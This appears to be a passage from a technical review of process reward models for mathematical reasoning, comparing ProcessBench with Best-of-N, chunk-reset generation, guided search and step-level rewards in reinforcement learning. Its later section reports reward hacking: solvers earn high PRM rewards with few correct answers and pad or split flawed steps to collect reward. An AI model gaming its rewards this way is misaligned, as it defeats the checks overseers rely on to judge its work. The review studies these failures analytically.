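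In their study of how to develop PRMs, Zhang and colleagues argue that the best rule for combining step scores depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, the product and the minimum both make sense. But scores from a PRM trained on rollouts estimate the chance of eventually reaching the correct answer. These estimates overlap, so multiplying them counts the same uncertainty several times, and the last score already reflects the whole solution. In their tests, the last score worked best for PRMs trained on rollout labels, while the product and the minimum worked better for those trained on labels from people or a language model.

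### What Best-of-N rewards

Researchers long judged PRMs mainly by Best-of-N. Zhang's group compared Best-of-N results with ProcessBench results. For Best-of-N, they used eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and scored each solution by multiplying its step scores. The Best-of-8 column gives the average share of correct answers across seven test sets.

| Judge | ProcessBench | Best-of-8 |
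|---|---|---|
| 7B PRM, human labels | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| 7B PRM, labels from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| 7B PRM, rollout labels (Qwen data) | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| 7B PRM, rollout labels (Math-Shepherd data) | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an outcome reward model | 38.9 | 68.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 69.3 |

The PRMs in the first three rows rank in opposite orders on the two measures, and all three did worse on Best-of-8 than a majority vote, which reached 66.2. The 72B PRM scored twice as high as the 72B outcome reward model (ORM) on ProcessBench, but only 0.4 points higher on Best-of-8.

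Zhang and colleagues conclude that a PRM can score well on Best-of-N by judging answers instead of steps. Their manual checks confirmed that right answers with flawed working are more common on harder problems. A PRM may therefore score lower on Best-of-N for correctly rejecting such a solution than for missing the flaw.

The group then tested PRMs on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer but a wrong step. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels located 3.8% of these errors, averaged over the four subsets, and the one trained on human labels located 38.2%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, trained on consensus-filtered labels, located 53.9%. No PRM from outside the group exceeded 28%.

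The position of the lowest step score is a third piece of evidence, because that score largely determines a solution's rank when step scores are combined by product or minimum. For Math-Shepherd's PRM, Skywork's 7B PRM and two versions of EurusPRM, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of the chosen solutions. The final step usually states the answer, so these PRMs were often ranking solutions by their answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to tuning PRMs for Best-of-N. Rollout labels could produce the same pattern without that tuning, because nothing is left to sample after the final step and its label depends only on whether the answer is right.

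Best-of-N is a bad measure of whether a PRM can judge steps, but it can still be useful to someone who only wants right answers.

### Redrawing rejected chunks

Best-of-N chooses among complete solutions, and every one of them may contain a mistake. Xiong and colleagues therefore used StepWiser during generation, in a method they call chunk-reset reasoning. The solver writes one chunk and StepWiser judges it. If StepWiser accepts the chunk, the solver continues. Otherwise, the system deletes the chunk and the solver tries again from the same point, up to five times.

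The next table gives average accuracy on MATH-500 and 1,000 held-out NuminaMath problems. The token counts are for MATH-500. Each judge is the best of its type by accuracy.

| Solver and judge | Accuracy | Tokens kept | Tokens rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, no judge | 31.2 | 616 | 0 |
| 1.5B, classifier | 35.2 | 596 | 476 |
| 1.5B, StepWiser | 36.9 | 596 | 885 |
| 7B, no judge | 57.4 | 610 | 0 |
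| 7B, classifier | 61.5 | 655 | 187 |
| 7B, StepWiser | 63.3 | 653 | 295 |

(The paper's text credits another version of the 7B StepWiser with 64.3, but its table gives 63.2, which matches the two test scores.)

With StepWiser, the 7B solver wrote 56% more tokens than it did alone, and the 1.5B solver wrote 2.4 times as many. These counts exclude the judge's tokens. A 7B solution has about seven chunks, so if each analysis took 300 tokens (an invented figure), the judge would write about 2,100 tokens, more than twice as many as the solver. The classifier writes almost nothing and still provides 4.1 of the 5.9 points gained. Xiong's group didn't compare the method with a majority vote that used the same amount of computation, so it isn't clear that redrawing is the best use of that computation.

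The researchers take the larger number of rejected tokens as direct evidence that StepWiser is better at finding errors. But a judge that rejects sound chunks also rejects more tokens. The 1.5B StepWiser trained on absolute labels rejected 1,069 tokens per solution, more than the version in the table, but reached only 35.6.

False alarms do fairly little harm when a solver redraws rejected chunks. Suppose 20% of a solver's chunks are wrong, and the judge rejects 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the sound ones. Of every 100 chunks, it accepts 8 wrong and 72 sound, so the share of wrong chunks falls from 20% to 10%. If the false-alarm rate rises to 30%, that share is still only 12.5%, though the solver needs about 1.6 attempts per accepted chunk instead of 1.25. The calculation assumes independent attempts, which is too optimistic when a solver has misunderstood the problem and keeps making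 the same mistake. False alarms matter more on ProcessBench, where a single one makes the judge's answer on a correct solution wrong.

### Guidance from a larger model's probabilities

Steering may not need a judge that can find errors. Chegini and Feizi (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers*, used an ordinary large model to guide a small one. The small model writes k candidate chunks of equal length, usually 20 tokens. The large model scores them without generating any text, and the system keeps the best-scoring chunk and repeats the process.

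For a chunk c that follows the text h, the average log-probability under a model M is

ℓ_M(c) = (1/|c|) Σ_j log M(c_j | h, c_1, …, c_{j−1}).

The better of their two methods scores a chunk by ℓ_large(c) − ℓ_small(c), which favours text that the large model is much more likely to write than the small one. If a chunk's typical token probability is 0.80 under the large model and 0.50 under the small one, its score is 0.47. If the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.84, the score is only 0.01, since the small model would probably have written the chunk anyway.

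Equal lengths matter because the large model gives longer reasoning steps higher probabilities, even after averaging over tokens. Comparing natural steps would therefore favour long ones. Cutting mid-sentence is not a problem here because no one has to judge the fragment.

The next table compares this method with a search in which Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B picks the best of k natural steps. The figures are averages over five maths test sets. The two smaller solvers had 32 candidates at each point, and the 7B solver had 16.

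| Solver and guide | Majority vote | PRM search | Probability-guided | Guide alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 32B guide | 41.5 | 49.8 | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 70B guide | 23.9 | 32.4 | 38.2 | 54.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 72B guide | 60.1 | 65.2 | 63.7 | 64.1 |

The probability method beat the PRM search with both small solvers, although it can't determine whether a step is wrong. Choosing the best of several candidates only requires ranking them. The PRM did better with the 7B solver, perhaps because that solver is closer in ability to its guide, so the two models' probabilities differ less. Two of the five test sets have only 40 and 30 problems, so small differences in the averages are unreliable.

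The last column shows that, in all three pairs, the guide gets more right answers by solving the problems itself in one attempt than the method does. Guidance therefore makes sense only if reading many short candidates takes less compute than having the large model write the solution, and Chegini and Feizi don't report the total compute.

Scores based on the large model's probabilities helped during generation but hurt when used afterwards to choose among complete solutions by the 1.5B model. Accuracy on MATH with this method fell from 55.8% with 8 solutions to 52.6% with 32, while the accuracy of a majority vote rose from 56.6% to 63.0%.

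The search with the PRM also made solutions longer. On GSM8K, the 1.5B solver averaged 311 tokens with the PRM and 173 with the probability method, compared with 159 unguided. The gap was smaller on MATH, with averages of 589 and 492 tokens.

### Choosing solutions to train on

A solver can also learn from the best of its own solutions. Xiong and colleagues sampled several solutions per problem, kept those with correct answers, and used StepWiser's average chunk score to pick one for fine-tuning. Since all the candidates had the correct answer, the judge could help only by recognising better reasoning.

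The 7B solver scored 60.1 before this training. It scored 60.9 after training on solutions selected by answer alone, 61.9 with the best classifier, and 63.0 with the best version of StepWiser. With 1,500 test problems in total, each average has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so any single comparison is weak evidence. But all three versions of StepWiser beat all three classifiers, and every classifier beat selection by answer, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

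### Step rewards in reinforcement learning

Using a judge's scores as rewards is riskier, because the solver adapts to them. The usual alternative is to reward only correct final answers. Under GRPO, the algorithm also used to train StepWiser, this penalises the correct early steps of a wrong solution as much as the mistake. If every solution in a group is wrong, the solver learns nothing from that group.

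Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, use a PRM only to find the first error. They examined 3,000 wrong solutions and found that, according to the PRM, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error. Their method, VPPO, gives a reward of 1 to a correct solution. In a wrong solution, it gives 0.5 to an opening section that ends before the first error and nothing to the rest.

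Suppose a group contains one right and one wrong solution, each 100 tokens long. Every token in the right solution gets a reward of 1. In the wrong solution, the first 40 tokens get 0.5 each and the rest get 0, for an average of 0.2. VPPO subtracts the group average, 0.6, from each token's reward. This leaves +0.4 for each token in the right solution, −0.1 for each token in the opening of the wrong one and −0.6 for each token after that. For an instruction-tuned solver, the researchers raise the −0.1 to 0 so that sound steps are never penalised. In a group of equally long wrong solutions with 40% of each rewarded, tokens in the openings get +0.3 and the rest get −0.2. A reward based only on answers would give every token in that group 0.

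The PRM was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, with a threshold of 0.8 chosen on ProcessBench. The table gives average accuracy on eight maths test sets. The "averaged scores" method adds the average of the PRM's step scores to the answer reward.

| Solver | Answer reward | Averaged scores | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, without thinking | 42.9 | 39.8 | 44.8 |

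VPPO gained 1.4 to 1.9 points over the answer reward, while averaging the PRM's scores lost 1.4 to 3.1. Whether the PRM helps or harms therefore depends on how the training uses it. VPPO uses the PRM only to locate the first error, which is the skill ProcessBench tests, and only in solutions already known to be wrong, so the PRM can't cause a right answer to be penalised.

One supporting experiment is weaker than it looks because some of its successes may come from extra attempts. On 8 of 30 AIME problems, the solver failed in all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from a sound opening. It made 32 attempts from each opening, so it could have had up to 1,024 tries per problem.

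*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) reports a larger gain for a 0.5B model trained on GSM8K. Accuracy was 63.7% with step rewards alone and 53.8% with answer rewards alone. Combining the two gave 61.1% with 90% of the weight on steps, 57.4% with equal weights, and 49.3% with 10% on steps, which was lower than with answer rewards alone.

A program, rather than a judge model, compared the solver's calculations with those in GSM8K's reference solutions, so the step reward used information that an answer key doesn't contain. The last reference calculation usually produces the answer, so the "steps only" reward also covered much of the outcome. The experiment supports using accurate step rewards for a small model on easy problems, but it doesn't support using a PRM.

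Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) tried several process rewards in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, but none gave a useful learning signal for any of three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. The tasks were artificial puzzles in linear algebra and logic, half of them impossible to solve from the information given. The group split the reasoning by sentences, line breaks or tags, and based the rewards on a language-model judge, the model's entropy or a match with known intermediate values. They don't report scores for these attempts, so we can't tell how close any came to working.

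The solvers may have struggled partly because they had almost no successes to learn from. With answer rewards alone, all three learned to answer "Unknown" to every linear algebra puzzle. Adding one correct worked solution to each training group raised the 1.7B model's accuracy on these puzzles from 50% to 99%.

### How a solver learns to please the judge

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring text more likely, whatever the reason for the score. If a judge wrongly approves some kind of step, the solver will eventually produce one, get rewarded and produce more. A judge that makes few mistakes on ordinary solutions may make many on the unusual ones that training then favours. In an extreme case, *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) found that solvers trained only on PRM rewards could earn rewards above 0.9 while getting fewer than 4% of answers right.

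The rule for combining step scores affects which tricks raise a solution's overall score. Suppose a four-step solution has three scores of 0.95 and one of 0.05. Its average is 0.73, but adding six trivial true steps, each scoring 0.95, would raise the average to 0.86. A sum would reward such padding even more. The minimum would stay at 0.05, but a solver could raise it by writing very little, which gives the judge less to reject.

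Liu, Yu and colleagues observed a different kind of padding. The first version of VPPO rewarded everything before the first error, and the solver marked its own steps by writing "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on. The solver learned to split a large step containing a mistake into many small ones, so that more text came before the error and was rewarded. The number of steps per solution rose substantially during training. The group removed most of this incentive by not rewarding the last part of the text before the error, a stretch as long as the problem itself. This reduced the number of steps and improved accuracy, but the method still relies on step boundaries that the solver controls.

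Even exact checks can have side effects. Palandye and colleagues penalised solutions with more than one and a half times as many steps as the reference, but their step-rewarded model still missed the reference length by 6.5 steps on average, against 3.6 for the answer-rewarded one. On a sample of 45 problems, 22% of its traces were logically valid, compared with 40% for the answer-rewarded model and 56% before training. The paper's abstract reports the opposite for both length and validity, but its results table supports these figures. The step-rewarded model got more answers right but wrote worse arguments, because the program checking its steps only matched numbers and didn't check how one line led to the next.

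### How far benchmark rank predicts usefulness

Zhang and colleagues tested 11 PRMs on both ProcessBench and Best-of-8. The rank correlation between the two measures is about 0.53, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relation. The two strongest PRMs lead on both measures, and without them the correlation falls to 0.14.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* gives ProcessBench and Best-of-8 scores for ten PRMs, using a different solver and different test sets, and the correlation between the two scores is 0.78. Even so, large differences on ProcessBench corresponded to small differences on Best-of-8. The paper's final PRM was 27 points ahead of its plain rollout version on ProcessBench but only 4.4 ahead on Best-of-8 (75.9 against 71.5). The plain version's Best-of-8 score was also lower than the 72.7 scored by the solver's single greedy answers. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B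 was 16 points ahead of the final PRM on ProcessBench but only 0.2 ahead on Best-of-8. A majority vote scored 75.8, almost the same as both of these PRMs.

In best-of-N tests, a good judge has little room to improve on a majority vote. In Zhang's tests, at least one of the eight solutions had the right answer for 74.7% of problems. A majority vote already reached 66.2%, so a perfect selector could add only 8.5 points. The 72B PRM added 3.1 points.

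Results from redrawing chunks follow ProcessBench scores more closely. Across the six 7B judges that Xiong and colleagues trained, the rank correlation with ProcessBench is 0.89 for redrawing chunks and 0.77 for choosing training data. These judges share a base model and a source of data, and most of the agreement comes from StepWiser beating the classifiers on all three tasks. Its lead was 15 to 25 points on ProcessBench, but about 2 points in redrawing chunks and about 1 in choosing training data.

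Whether better error finding improves reinforcement learning is largely untested. VPPO depends on finding the first error, so a PRM that scores higher on ProcessBench should improve its results, but the experiments used only one PRM. Training the same solver with several PRMs of different accuracy would test this. The experiment would also have to track the length and validity of the solutions, because a PRM that is accurate on ProcessBench's fixed solutions may not stay accurate on those of a solver trained on its judgements.
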